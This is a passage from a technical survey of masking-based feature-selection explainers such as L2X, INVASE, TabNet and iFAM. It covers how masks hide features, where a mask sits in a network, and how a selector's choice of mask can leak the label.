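| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | 59.3 | 59.7 | 111.5 | 107.8 |

Gumbel-Softmax did best throughout, even though the networks had to use hard choices in the test. However, these units sit inside a network and do not hide inputs. Hard masks have a further advantage in a masking module, because features hidden by a soft mask may still be readable.

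### Stretched distributions and sparsemax

Two kinds of mask contain exact zeros and still pass gradients. Hard concrete masks start from the on/off version of a Concrete sample, which lies strictly between 0 and 1. They stretch it to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then set everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1. HardKuma masks, which are common in models that select words from a text, do the same with the Kumaraswamy distribution. The selector outputs two positive numbers a and b for each feature, and the module draws

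t = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)
m = min(1, max(0, 1.2t − 0.1))

With a = b = 1, t is uniform, and the mask is exactly 0 in 8.3% of draws and exactly 1 in another 8.3%. With a = b = 0.5, the shares rise to 16% for 0 and 21% for 1. The module can compute the probability of a zero directly from a and b, so the penalty on the expected number of features shown has an exact gradient.

For the prediction loss, draws of exactly 0 or 1 pass no gradient, but draws in between do. The gradient is unbiased for the loss under this distribution, and there is no temperature to lower. Its variance still depends on how sharply the loss changes between draws. Some draws are also fractional, including nearly two thirds of them in the second case. If these values are rounded to 0 or 1 for the final explanation, the predictor receives masks unlike many of those used in training.

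Sparsemax uses no random numbers at all. It subtracts a threshold t from every score and sets negative results to zero:

m_i = max(0, a_i − t), with t chosen so that the mask adds up to 1

For the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, sparsemax uses a threshold of 0.4 and gives the mask 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Softmax would give 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. Sparsemax adds no sampling variance, and its gradient is exact for the loss with these fractional masks. But a feature with a mask value of zero gets no gradient through its own score, so it can return only if other changes bring it above the threshold.

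TabNet, a network for tables, builds its masks this way. It works in several steps, each with its own sparsemax mask over the columns. The scores for a mask depend on what the previous step computed, and a column's score falls if earlier steps have used it. Each step processes the masked columns, and the final prediction combines the outputs of all steps. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) contrasts this single network with the separate selector and predictor of L2X, INVASE and REAL-X. *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) points out that TabNet's complexity and the number of columns it can select both grow in proportion to the number of steps. Each mask may be small while together they cover much of the table, so someone who wants a sufficient set has to count every column that any step used.

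### L2X: a fixed number of features

The objective of L2X is to maximise the mutual information I(X_S; Y) between a set S of k input features and the output Y of an existing model, over all rules for choosing S. Chen and colleagues prove that the best rule picks, for each input, the set with the lowest expected −log p(Y | x_S), where the expectation uses the model's own probabilities for that input.

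Nobody can compute p(Y | x_S) for a typical model, so L2X trains a predictor g to approximate it. Apart from a constant, the mutual information is the average of log p(Y | x_S), and replacing p with any other distribution g can only lower that average. The average of log g is therefore a lower bound on it, and training g raises the bound towards the true value. Choosing four patches out of 49 gives 211,876 possible sets, too many to train a predictor for each, so L2X uses one network for all sets and replaces the hidden features with zeros.

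To produce a mask during training, L2X draws k Gumbel-Softmax samples at a temperature of 0.1 and takes the largest value for each feature. Call the result V. Training then maximises the average over inputs of

sum over y of p(y | x) × log g(y | V ⊙ x)

where p(y | x) is the output of the model being explained. Gradients reach both networks. For a new input, L2X uses no random numbers. It ranks the features by the selector's scores and shows the top k.

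The k samples are independent, so more than one can choose the same feature. With the probabilities in the worked example (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) and k = 2, both samples choose the same feature 38% of the time, and the mask then shows only one feature. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (2019) replaces this step with a sampler that draws k different features. The change raised agreement with the original model by up to one percentage point. In one film review with fewer than k words, the new sampler kept every word, while L2X kept only some and the model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52.

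In 2018 Chen and colleagues presented L2X as the first method to explain black-box models in real time. On film reviews averaging 231 words, they kept the ten words that L2X chose, replaced the rest with zeros and ran the original model again. Its prediction stayed the same for 90.8% of the reviews. When they kept four of 49 image patches, a classifier that distinguishes the digits 3 and 8 made the same prediction as before for 95.8% of the images. Running the original model is a better check than using L2X's own predictor, but the zeros can cause missingness bias, and a selector can choose words that reveal the answer.

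L2X needs a lot of data for some tasks. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) tested it on data with 11 features, where the label depends on the product of two. After training on 10,000 examples, L2X found 30% of the relevant features, not much better than picking two of the 11 at random. After a million examples, it found all of them.

### INVASE: a different number for each input

INVASE charges a price λ for each feature and minimises the average of

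D( p(Y | x) || p(Y | x_S) ) + λ|S|

Since neither distribution is known, INVASE trains two networks to estimate them: a predictor that receives the masked input and a baseline network that receives the full one. Both learn the true labels. The selector outputs a probability for each feature, and the module draws every mask entry independently as 0 or 1. For a drawn mask m, the loss for the selector is

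log q_base(y | x) − log q_pred(y | masked x) + λ|m|

INVASE uses the score-function estimator, which multiplies this loss by ∇ log P(m). Jethani and colleagues note that the baseline term does not alter the objective for the selector or the predictor, because it does not depend on the mask. It only reduces the estimator's variance. An input that is hard to classify even with every feature visible has a high prediction loss under any mask, and the baseline keeps that loss from being attributed to the mask.

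In the three-feature example, let x1 = +1, x2 = +1 and x3 = −1, with a label of +1. Suppose both estimates are perfect, every feature has a probability of 0.5, and λ = 0.1. A mask that shows x1 and x3 adds no prediction loss and a penalty of 0.2. Multiplying this penalty by m − p gives a gradient of 0.1 for x1 and x3 and −0.1 for x2. Gradient descent therefore lowers the scores of x1 and x3, even though these two features are sufficient to predict the label.

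A mask that shows only x2 has a prediction loss of ln(1/0.75), or 0.29, plus a penalty of 0.1. The gradient is −0.19 for x1 and x3 and 0.19 for x2. Together, the two draws raise the scores of x1 and x3 and lower the score of x2. The selector learns from the difference between good and bad masks, so a single draw can easily move the scores in the wrong direction.

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) presented its varying number of selected features as the main advance over earlier methods, and reported that it significantly outperformed them on synthetic and real data. Later work qualified these results by finding that both L2X and INVASE can omit switch features.

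INVASE was also much slower than L2X and REAL-X when Ellinson and colleagues ran the methods on the same hardware with 10,000 training examples. L2X took 3 seconds, REAL-X 76 seconds and INVASE 79 minutes. Most of the gap between REAL-X and INVASE comes from the number of passes over the data, which was 500 for REAL-X and 10,000 for INVASE. Each pass took roughly 0.15 seconds for REAL-X and 0.5 seconds for INVASE.

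### Controlling the size of the mask

A fixed k is easy to understand and makes explanations easy to compare. But it selects the same number of features for every input, however many are needed. If k = 5 and three features are enough, the explanation also includes two irrelevant ones. If the input has no more than k features, as with a very short review, the explanation includes all of them.

A price λ adapts to the input, but its effect depends on the scale of the loss. In the three-feature example, suppose the predictor gives the true probabilities for any set and the loss is in bits. Showing nothing costs 1 bit. The best single feature, whichever of x1 and x2 equals the label, costs 0.415 + λ, and a sufficient pair costs 2λ. The selector should therefore show:

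- two features if λ is below 0.415;
- one feature if λ is between 0.415 and 0.585;
- nothing if λ is above 0.585.

At λ = 0, showing all three features is as good as showing a pair, so nothing stops the selector from revealing the whole input. (With a score based on probability instead of log probability, as in the earlier comparison of the three rules, no price made a single feature the unique best choice.)

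The selector often hides every feature, even at penalty levels where a better mask exists. At the start of training, the predictor has not yet learned to use the features, so hiding them reduces accuracy only slightly and avoids the whole penalty. Once they are hidden, the predictor cannot learn to use them. The risk is greatest when features matter only in combination, because revealing just one of them does not improve accuracy.

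Choosing λ by prediction accuracy on separate data, the usual method, can lead to poor explanations. In Ellinson and colleagues' main tests, the values of λ that gave INVASE the best predictions did not give the best explanations. The difference was extreme when they added 89 irrelevant features to the task with the product of two features. They chose λ = 1.2 by the usual method, and INVASE's F1 score for finding the relevant features was 0, compared with 100 at λ = 0.6.

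A penalty that grows during training gives the predictor time to learn. Sun and Wang (2022), in *Toward Causal-Aware RL*, adapted INVASE to find out which of a simulated agent's controls matter for its task. They raise λ gradually from zero and also replace the penalty with

λ × | |S| − d × r |

where d is the number of features and r is a target share that falls from, say, one half to zero. At first the selector has to show about half of the features, so it cannot settle on an empty mask.

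Ellinson and colleagues compared growth rates for the penalty in Hide&Seek, their design with a selector and a predictor. At pass t of T, the penalty is (t/T)^q times its final value. The table gives averages over six synthetic tasks. F1 combines the other two measures for each input.

| q | Penalty halfway through training | Relevant features found | Irrelevant share of the selection | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
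| 0.5 | 71% | 38.3% | 5.3% | 44.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 78.4% | 2.7% | 82.9 |
| 2 | 25% | 97.7% | 2.5% | 97.3 |
| 3 | 13% | 98.5% | 4.3% | 96.7 |
| 5 | 3% | 98.9% | 6.7% | 95.4 |

When the penalty grew early, the module hid most of the relevant features. When it grew very late, the module kept more irrelevant ones, because the full penalty applied only briefly. All these runs used the same final penalty, so the best rate might be different for another final penalty.

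None of these controls prevents the selector from choosing the same set of features for every input. Suppose that early in training it mostly selects x1 and x3. The predictor learns to use them but is rarely trained on x2. When the selector then picks x2 and x3 for an input where x2 determines the label, the predictor does badly, and the selector learns to avoid x2. The module can get stuck at 75% accuracy, although two well-chosen features would allow 100%. A high temperature or a low initial penalty makes the masks more varied early in training, which trains the predictor on other sets.

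A masking module that selects the same features for every input can still be accurate, since those features may be enough to predict the label. On images of the digits 3 and 8, Ellinson and colleagues found that the patches INVASE highlighted varied less from one digit to the next than those Hide&Seek highlighted, although every method compared classified at least 99.1% of the images correctly. They judged the variation from a few example images. A more systematic check would count how many different masks the selector produces across a test set, and compare the module's accuracy with the accuracy achieved using the best single feature set for all inputs.

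### Why a soft mask does not hide

A predictor can undo a mask value of 0.1 by multiplying the feature by 10. In the three-feature example, it doesn't need to rescale, because only the sign of a feature matters and any positive mask value preserves the sign.

A penalty on the sum of the mask values makes this worse. The penalty is the same for one hundred features at 0.01 each as for a single feature at 1, so the selector can shrink every value, and the predictor can compensate, until the penalty is close to zero and the whole input is still available. A penalty on the number of nonzero entries would stay high, but it has no useful gradient for masks that are never exactly zero.

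The Gumbel-Softmax masks in L2X can also, in principle, let a network recover features they are meant to hide. In the worked draw at a temperature of 0.1, x1 and x3 kept 1.3% and 0.002% of their values. A network is unlikely to learn to multiply x3 by the factor of about 50,000 needed to recover it, but x1 would need a factor of only about 77. The fraction also changes with every draw, which makes a feature's size hard to recover, though not its sign. Because L2X outputs a hard set of k features, a user can run the predictor on that set alone to check whether it had relied on what remained of the other features. In TabNet, a feature with a mask value of exactly zero is hidden in that step, but one with a value of 0.05 is not, even if it looks faint on a chart of the mask.

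Hard masks avoid the problem. The score-function and straight-through estimators both give the predictor a mask of zeros and ones during training, so the values of hidden features never reach it. A soft mask can also restrict information if enough noise is added to the masked features, as in IBA. For example, if a feature that is +1 or −1 is multiplied by a mask value of 0.1, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.9 is added, the best guess at the feature's sign is right only 54% of the time.

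Whether a partial mask hides a feature depends on the kind of noise mixed in. Hide&Seek replaces the hidden share of each feature with a random value from the same column of the data, so a mask value of 0.1 gives z = 0.1x + 0.9x̂, where x is the true value and x̂ is the random one. If the column contains only +1 and −1, z is 1.0 or −0.8 when x is +1, and −1.0 or 0.8 when x is −1. A predictor that has learned this pattern can always recover x. Columns with continuous values are safer, and Ellinson and colleagues used such features in their synthetic tests. For yes/no columns, only a mask value of exactly zero or continuous noise prevents the predictor from recovering x.

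## Where the mask has to sit in the network

A mask of exact zeros and ones can still fail to hide anything if the network applies it too late. Many image models process the whole image first and then multiply the resulting feature map by the mask. By then, the values at one location may depend on pixels from anywhere in the image.

### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can affect its value. In a convolutional network with 3 × 3 filters, a unit in the first layer depends on a square 3 pixels wide, a unit in the second layer on a square 5 pixels wide, and each further layer adds 2. If every layer also halves the resolution, the widths grow much faster, to 3, 7, 15 and so on, and the seventh exceeds the width of a 224-pixel photograph. *HM* (2022), a paper on image segmentation, points out that one cell of a late feature map can therefore contain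 both the object and its background. A mask on that map has to keep or discard both together.

A vision transformer represents each image patch as a token, and attention lets every token take in information from every other, so each token's receptive field covers the whole image after one layer.

The receptive field shows only what could reach a location. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) tested what does by training a simple classifier on one output token per photograph from DINOv2-g, a large vision transformer trained without labels. About 2% of the tokens have unusually large values, and these mostly come from plain background patches. On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the classifier identified the species 84.9% of the time from one of these tokens, compared with 18.6% from an ordinary token and 91.3% from the class token,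 which summarises the whole image. Information about the bird had therefore often reached tokens from background patches such as sky or water.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) found the same pattern in some other transformers but not all. With OpenCLIP-B, classification accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 69.48% using unusually large tokens and 59.22% using ordinary ones. With PVT-b2, which shrinks the image in stages, ordinary tokens gave the higher accuracy (69.29% versus 63.54%).

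This information spreads partly through the class token, which collects information from all patches and which the patches can read back. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) traced this in DINOv2-L. By layer 15, the background patches that would later develop large values gave 40% of their attention to the class token. Blocking patches from reading the class token in every layer reduced the average size of these tokens from 523 to 124. However, this block would not hide a region, because patches can still read each other directly.

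### Late and early masking

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, distinguish two arrangements. Let h_s be the selector, h_p the main part of the predictor and g its final classification layer. Late masking computes

y = g( h_p(x) ⊙ h_s(x) )

and early masking computes

y = g( h_p(x, s) ), where s is the selector's mask of zeros and ones

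Early masking hides regions of the image before h_p processes it, whereas late masking removes part of h_p's output after h_p has processed the full image.

*Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, compared the two using the same masks. A segmentation network, trained on the outlines supplied with CUB, marked the bird in each photograph. The classifiers were trained on CUB, then tested on the same birds pasted onto backgrounds from other photographs. The table shows their accuracy on the new backgrounds. In the "frozen" runs, only the final classification layer was trainable.

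| Network | Mask | Frozen | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | none | 65.96% | 76.20% |
| ConvNeXt-B | late | 77.95% | 78.42% |
| ConvNeXt-B | early | 80.10% | 87.01% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | none | 76.55% | 68.36% |
| ViT-B | late | 76.55% | 74.76% |
| ViT-B | early | 86.93% | 88.81% |

Late masking made no difference to the frozen transformer. It helped the frozen convolutional network almost as much as early masking did, which suggests that information in that network stays fairly close to where it started, despite its large receptive fields. Full training removed most of this advantage. The late-masked ConvNeXt-B ended only about two points ahead of the unmasked version and almost nine behind the early-masked one.

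The group also tried an intermediate position for the mask in the fully trained ConvNeXt-B. Accuracy on the new backgrounds was 78.42% with the mask after the last stage, 80.04% with it one stage earlier, and 87.01% with it on the image itself. They could not find stable training settings for the same experiment on the transformer.

### A two-stage transformer

The 2023 masks depended on hand-drawn outlines. The 2025 model, iFAM, learns its masks from image labels alone.

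Its selector is PDiscoFormer, an existing method that divides an image into K object parts plus background. PDiscoFormer learns a prototype (a typical token) for each part, such as a wing, and assigns every image token to a part or to the background. Its training losses also encode assumptions about shape, for example that background is more common near the edges of the image. All classes share the same parts, so a wing should get the same label on a gull and on a sparrow.

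The assignments are close to 0 or 1 but still soft. iFAM rounds them, merges the K parts into a single mask and trains the selector through the rounding step with straight-through gradients. The second stage is a separate transformer that classifies the selected tokens. In each of its layers, attention is

softmax( QKᵀ / √D + M ) V

where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values that the layer computes from the tokens (this K is unrelated to the number of parts), and D is the length of a query. M_ij is minus infinity if token i or token j is hidden, and 0 otherwise. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so a score of minus infinity gives a weight of exactly zero.

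The second stage also contains register tokens, extra tokens with no image content that the network can use as working space. They can attend only to the selected patches. If a register could attend to the background, it could pass background information to a bird patch.

### A four-token example

Suppose an image has four tokens, one each for a bird's head, its wing, the water and the sky. The table shows how the head token attends to the others in one attention layer. To keep the arithmetic simple, each token's value is a single number.

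| | Head | Wing | Water | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e to the power of the score | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight without a mask | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weight with water and sky hidden | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0 | 0 |
| Value | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

Without a mask, the output for the head is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 10, or 4.0. If replacing the water with land changes the third value from 10 to −10 but leaves the scores unchanged, that output drops to 0. Late masking would delete the water and sky tokens after this step, but the head token alone would still show whether the bird was on water or land.

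With the attention mask, the output is 0.571 × 2 + 0.429 × 4, or 2.86, for both backgrounds. It would stay 2.86 even if the new background changed the scores, because a hidden token contributes nothing to the output or to the total that softmax divides by.

A large finite penalty does not fully hide a token because, as Ma and colleagues note, softmax gives every unmasked token some positive weight when the scores are finite. Subtracting 5 from the scores of the water and sky still leaves the water with a weight of about 0.002. Swapping water for land then changes the output by about 0.04, and later layers could amplify that difference.

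The formula is undefined for hidden tokens because all their scores are minus infinity, which makes softmax divide zero by zero. An implementation has to drop these tokens or give them a fixed output. Either is safe because no visible token attends to them.

The mask must also apply in every layer. If the first layer is unmasked, information about the water enters the head token there, and masks in later layers can't remove it. If only the first layer is masked, that information can enter the head token in the second.

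Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking follows the same principle in convolutional networks by carrying the mask from layer to layer. Information Bottleneck Attribution usually adds noise at a deep layer instead, so it has the same weakness as late masking.

### Tests with misleading backgrounds

Aniraj and colleagues tested iFAM on images whose backgrounds could mislead a classifier:

- Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. The hardest test cases are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.
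- Waterbird200 uses the same kind of composite images but asks for the species, after training on ordinary CUB photographs.
- MetaShift asks whether an animal is a cat or a dog. The training photographs mostly show cats indoors and dogs outdoors, while the test photographs are all indoors.
- The ImageNet-9 background challenge replaces the background of each object with one from the same class ("Mixed-Same") or from a random class ("Mixed-Rand"). The difference in accuracy indicates how much a model relies on the background.

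The usual measure for Waterbirds and MetaShift is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the hardest combination of animal and background. The table compares iFAM with PDiscoFormer alone, which applies its soft masks late. The first two rows use four parts and the other rows use one.

| Test | PDiscoFormer (late) | iFAM (early) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird200, accuracy | 76.0% | 86.1% |
| MetaShift, worst group | 75.5% | 88.6% |
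| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Same | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | 88.6% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet-9, difference | 5.3 points | 2.4 points |

The second stage helped most when the background was misleading and slightly reduced accuracy when the background was helpful. The table overstates the gain on MetaShift, because the group gives 81.0% as the best baseline result. iFAM's worst-group accuracy on MetaShift fell to 78.8% with eight parts instead of four.

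Using ground-truth masks makes it possible to test the mask's position separately from its quality. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 97.2% with the true outline as an early mask and 84.0% with it as a late mask. iFAM reached 97.0% with its own learned masks. But a DINOv2 transformer trained on whole images without a mask reached 95.8%, so most of iFAM's performance on this test may come from its pretrained network. The benefit of masking is clearer on Waterbird200, where the same kind of unmasked transformer scored only 68.4%.

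iFAM differs from PDiscoFormer in using hard masks as well as early ones. When the group gave the second stage soft masks, accuracy on Waterbird200 fell only from 86.1% to 85.7%, and worst-group accuracy on MetaShift from 88.6% to 86.3%. Most of the improvement in these tests therefore came from moving the mask and adding the second stage. Hard masks are still necessary for the guarantee, because a soft one leaves every path slightly open.

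### Removing parts at test time

The second stage receives only the selected parts, so a user can remove one without retraining. In the eight-part MetaShift model, one part mostly covered indoor objects, which appear with cats in the training photographs. Removing it raised worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 81.7%. Removing any other part had no effect or made the results worse.

A second intervention reclassifies individual tokens as background if they are further from their part's prototype than 99% of the tokens assigned to that part in training. Together, the two interventions raised the MetaShift figure to 83.0%, still below the 88.6% of the model trained with four parts from the start.

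The group repeated this on chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, where a model can infer the diagnosis from a drainage tube. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), for which guessing scores 50. Both interventions together raised iFAM's worst-group AUC from 65.9 to 69.0 but lowered its average from 92.1 to 91.1. The same interventions raised PDiscoFormer's worst-group AUC by only 0.1 from 48.1, possibly because the locations left after late masking already contained information about the tube.

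A user can find the harmful part by removing each part in turn and measuring the effect. The user has to measure this on separate validation images, because choosing a part by its effect on the test images would exaggerate the gain from removing it.

### Masks on the weights

Attention masks block paths between tokens. In a fully connected network, a designer can instead remove individual connections. *MADE* (2015) does this by replacing each layer's weight matrix W with W ⊙ M, where M has a 1 for every connection to keep and a 0 for every connection to remove. Together, the masks ensure that each output depends only on the inputs it is allowed to use.

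To check what can reach an output, multiply the layers' masks together:

P = M_L × … × M_2 × M_1

In *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) explain that each entry of P counts the paths from one input to one output. If an entry is zero, every path between that input and output contains a removed connection, so the input cannot affect the output, whatever weights the network learns.

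Suppose a network has inputs x1, x2 and x3, three hidden units and two outputs. Output y1 may use x1 and x3, and output y2 may use x2 and x3. Chen, Shi and colleagues give a quick procedure for finding suitable masks:

1. Copy the permitted patterns into the first mask, repeating them until every hidden unit has one. Hidden units h1 and h3 then read x1 and x3, and h2 reads x2 and x3.
2. Connect each output to every hidden unit that reads only permitted inputs. Output y1 connects to h1 and h3, and y2 connects to h2.

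In matrix form, with one row per receiving unit:

```
M_1 = 1 0 1      M_2 = 1 0 1      P = M_2 × M_1 = 2 0 2
      0 1 1            0 1 0                      0 1 1
      1 0 1
```

The first row of P shows two paths to y1 from x1, none from x2 and two from x3. Adding a connection from h2 to y1 would change that row to 2 1 3, and x2 could then affect y1 through h2. Inspecting the layers one at a time can miss such a path, but it appears in the product.

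The test is conclusive only when the entry is zero, which *Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (2019) calls sufficient for independence. A nonzero entry allows an influence but doesn't prove one, because a learned weight on the path may be zero or two paths may cancel out. The masks also have to cover every operation that mixes units. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, requires adding the identity matrix to that layer's mask. A normalisation step that averages over all the units in a layer would connect every input to every output.

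The same count works for attention if a 1 means that one token can attend to another. In the four-token example, two open layers give four paths from the water token to the head token, and a mask at the end removes none of them. If only the first layer is open, two paths remain, one through the head token and one through the wing token. If only the second layer is open and the water token has kept its content, one path remains. If both layers are masked, no paths remain.

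Weight masks are the same for every input, so they cannot by themselves hide x2 in one case and x1 in the next. Ketenci, Urteaga and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Shapley Network*, combine them with a replacement that varies by input. Their weight masks ensure that each feature's embedding depends on that feature alone. With three features and two numbers per embedding, the product of the masks has this pattern, where a, b and c are positive and each row belongs to one feature:

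```
a a 0 0 0 0
0 0 b b 0 0
0 0 0 0 c c
```

To hide a feature, the network replaces that feature's embedding with a learned baseline vector before combining any features. This removes the feature completely, because no other embedding contains information about it. On five synthetic datasets, this design had lower prediction errors than an ordinary network that received baseline values and a list of the missing features. The guarantee of complete removal follows from the zeros in the matrix, not from this comparison, which measured accuracy.

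### What the selector still sees

Attention masks and weight masks guarantee that hidden features can't affect the predictor's output while the mask stays fixed. In iFAM, for example, changing the hidden pixels but keeping the same mask leaves the output exactly the same. But if the whole system is run again, the selector also receives the changed pixels and may choose a different mask, which can change the output.

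Waterbird200 shows the same birds as CUB on new backgrounds, but iFAM's accuracy with 16 parts was 90.6% on CUB and 86.2% on Waterbird200. The backgrounds can only have affected the predictor through the selector's choices, including background patches that it selected by mistake. On Waterbird200, the overlap between the selected area and the bird's true outline was 70.2%. Removing tokens far from their prototypes raised it to 73.1%.

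A selector may also keep background because it helps with the training task. When Aniraj and colleagues used a single part and removed the losses that shape it, accuracy on Waterbird200 was 80.2%, compared with 84.2% for the normal one-part model. The attention mask worked equally well in both models, but it can only block what the selector excludes.

The mask can carry information about the background even if every visible patch belongs to the bird, because the selector can use the water to decide which of the bird's patches to show.

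## How the choice of mask can give away the answer

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and had it select a single pixel from each image for the predictor. The predictor still classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that received every pixel. One pixel of a digit cannot contain that much information. A separate model, trained on random masks, classified only 11.4% of the images correctly from the same pixels, which is about as good as guessing.

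The label can leak through the mask because the selector receives the whole image and can classify the digit itself. It can then show the same pixel for every 3, a different one for every 8, and so on. The predictor only has to learn which position stands for which digit, and can ignore the pixel's brightness.

Such a code can arise during training without anyone designing it. Suppose the selector shows some pixel slightly more often for 7s. The predictor learns to answer "7" when that pixel is visible. This lowers the loss whenever the selector shows the pixel for a 7, so the selector learns to show it for 7s more often. The predictor can infer the mask from the masked input alone, because masking usually sets hidden features to zero and a continuous feature is almost never exactly zero otherwise.

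The usual way of choosing the mask's size makes the problem worse. Jethani and colleagues tried limits between 1 and 200 pixels and kept the smallest that gave an accuracy within 5% of the full model's. This rule makes sense if the accuracy comes from the shown pixels, but if the choice of mask gives away the answer, the rule favours the limit at which the pixels explain least.

### One feature that does the work of two

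In the three-feature example, suppose the selector shows only the feature that determines the label, which is x1 when x3 is negative and x2 when x3 is positive. The shown value then always equals the label, so the predictor can copy it and predict every label correctly with complete confidence.

But x1 or x2 alone supports a probability of only 75%. The rest of the confidence comes from the selector's choice of which feature to show. It shows x1 only when x3 is negative, so the position of the visible feature reveals the sign of x3.

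| What the predictor receives | Information about the label |
|---|---|
| which feature the selector chose, without its value | 0 bits |
| the value of x1, on every input | 0.19 bits |
| the chosen feature and its value | 1 bit |

Here, the position alone carries no information about the label, because x3 is independent of the label. In the digit example, the position carried nearly all of that information. By trying to predict the label from the mask alone, we could therefore detect the code in the digit example but not the one here.

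The resulting explanations are hard to understand. For an input with x1 = −1, x2 = +1 and x3 positive, the label is +1 and the explanation is "x2 = +1". If x3 turns negative, the label becomes −1 and the explanation becomes "x1 = −1", although neither x1 nor x2 has changed. The explanations never show x3, which caused the change.

With a penalty of λ per feature, this selector incurs half the penalty of one that shows x3 and the feature it points to. The selector can lower the penalty further by computing the label and encoding it in the mask, showing nothing if the label is +1 and x1 if it is −1.

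| Selector | Features shown, on average | Accuracy of the trained predictor | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| shows x3 and the feature it points to | 2 | 100% | 2λ |
| shows only the feature x3 points to | 1 | 100% | λ |
| shows x1 for one label and nothing for the other | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5λ |

Under the objective that L2X and INVASE share, the least informative of the three explanations has the lowest loss.

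### How few features a code needs

Jethani and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Lemma 1. It assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than features, and that the penalty rises with every feature shown. At the optimum of the joint objective, the selector then shows at most one feature. The proof counts masks:

1. With d features, there are d masks that show exactly one feature, plus the empty mask.
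2. If there are no more than d classes, each class can have its own mask. The selector works out the class and outputs the matching mask, and the predictor looks up the class.
3. The predictions are then perfect. A solution that shows more features cannot predict better, and it pays a larger penalty.

For the digit images, the position of one visible pixel out of 784 can carry up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits. When there are more classes than features, the mask may need to show a few more features to encode the class. For example, an image cut into 49 patches has 1,226 masks that show at most two patches, which is enough to give each of ImageNet's thousand classes its own mask.

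Lemma 3 extends the argument to uncertain labels by letting each mask stand for a list of class probabilities instead of a single class. A table with 20 columns has 211 masks that show at most two columns. For a yes/no label, these are enough to encode the probability of "yes" to within a quarter of a percentage point, so the predictor can recover it without using any value in the table.

Training does not always reach such an optimum. On the digit images, INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation with so many features. BASE-X, a jointly trained module they built for comparison, selected few or no pixels for some 1s and 7s. They also warn that if a network learns to output a separate linear model to explain each input, the weights of that model can encode the answer too.

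### Why switch features disappear

A selector can leak information even when every feature it shows is relevant. Lemma 2 covers labels generated by a decision tree in which switch features determine the branch and each branch ends in a rule that uses its own set of features. These sets may overlap, but no two may be identical. The joint objective then favours a selector that omits every feature used only for branching.

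The proof compares two selectors. One shows the switch features along the branch and the features in the final rule, and the other shows only the features in the final rule. Each set of final features belongs to one branch, so the mask identifies which rule to apply. Both selectors therefore allow the best possible predictions, but the one that omits the switches has a smaller penalty. In the chest pain example, an explanation that shows only cardiac imaging reveals to the predictor that troponin was abnormal, but a doctor reading it would not learn that troponin mattered.

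Jethani and colleagues tested this on three synthetic datasets with 11 features, where the sign of x11 determines which of two formulas generates the label. According to the lemma, the methods should never select x11. In practice, L2X selected it on 24% to 62% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and INVASE on 38% to 47%. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's selections of x11 to incomplete training. L2X has to select a fixed number of features, so it may include x11 when it has places left over.

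Accuracy did not reveal the omission. On the first dataset, INVASE was the most accurate of the four methods compared, at 71.3%, although it showed the switch on only 41% of inputs.

### A loss that rewards the wrong selector

Lemma 1 requires a limited number of classes, and Lemma 2 requires branches that use different features. Some problems meet neither condition. For example, suppose the output is a number equal to x1 if x3 is negative and −x1 otherwise, plus a little noise. There are no classes, and both branches use x1. Ellinson and colleagues prove that leakage can lower the loss in such cases too.

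Their theorem compares two losses. The intended one is the INVASE objective, which charges λ per feature and measures how far the prediction from x_S falls from p(y | x). In practice, the predictor receives a full-length vector z, in which a replacement value marks each hidden feature. With q as the predictor's distribution, training therefore minimises the average of

D( p(y | x) || q(y | z) ) + λ|S|

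z contains the values of the shown features and also reveals which features those are. The theorem states that the loss based on z is an ill-posed stand-in for the intended loss, meaning that different selectors minimise the two losses. It applies when some feature affects the output whatever the values of the other features, but only through the range that feature falls in. It also assumes that λ is small enough that the best selector under the intended loss shows every important feature.

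The proof builds a better solution from the intended one:

1. Start with the best selector and predictor under the intended loss. This selector always shows x3.
2. Change the selector so that it hides x3 whenever x3 is negative.
3. Change the predictor so that it treats a hidden x3 as negative.
4. The predictions stay the same, because only the sign of x3 mattered, and the penalty falls by λ on every input where x3 is negative.

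If x3 is negative half the time, the average number of features shown falls from 2 to 1.5. The module can hide the switch in any one of its ranges, so it saves most by choosing the most common one. Ellinson and colleagues conclude in a corollary that a module can have a misidentification rate at least as high as the probability of that range. This rate is the share of inputs on which the module hides the switch and so presents it as unimportant. It is 50% for a balanced switch and 80% for one that falls in a single range 80% of the time.

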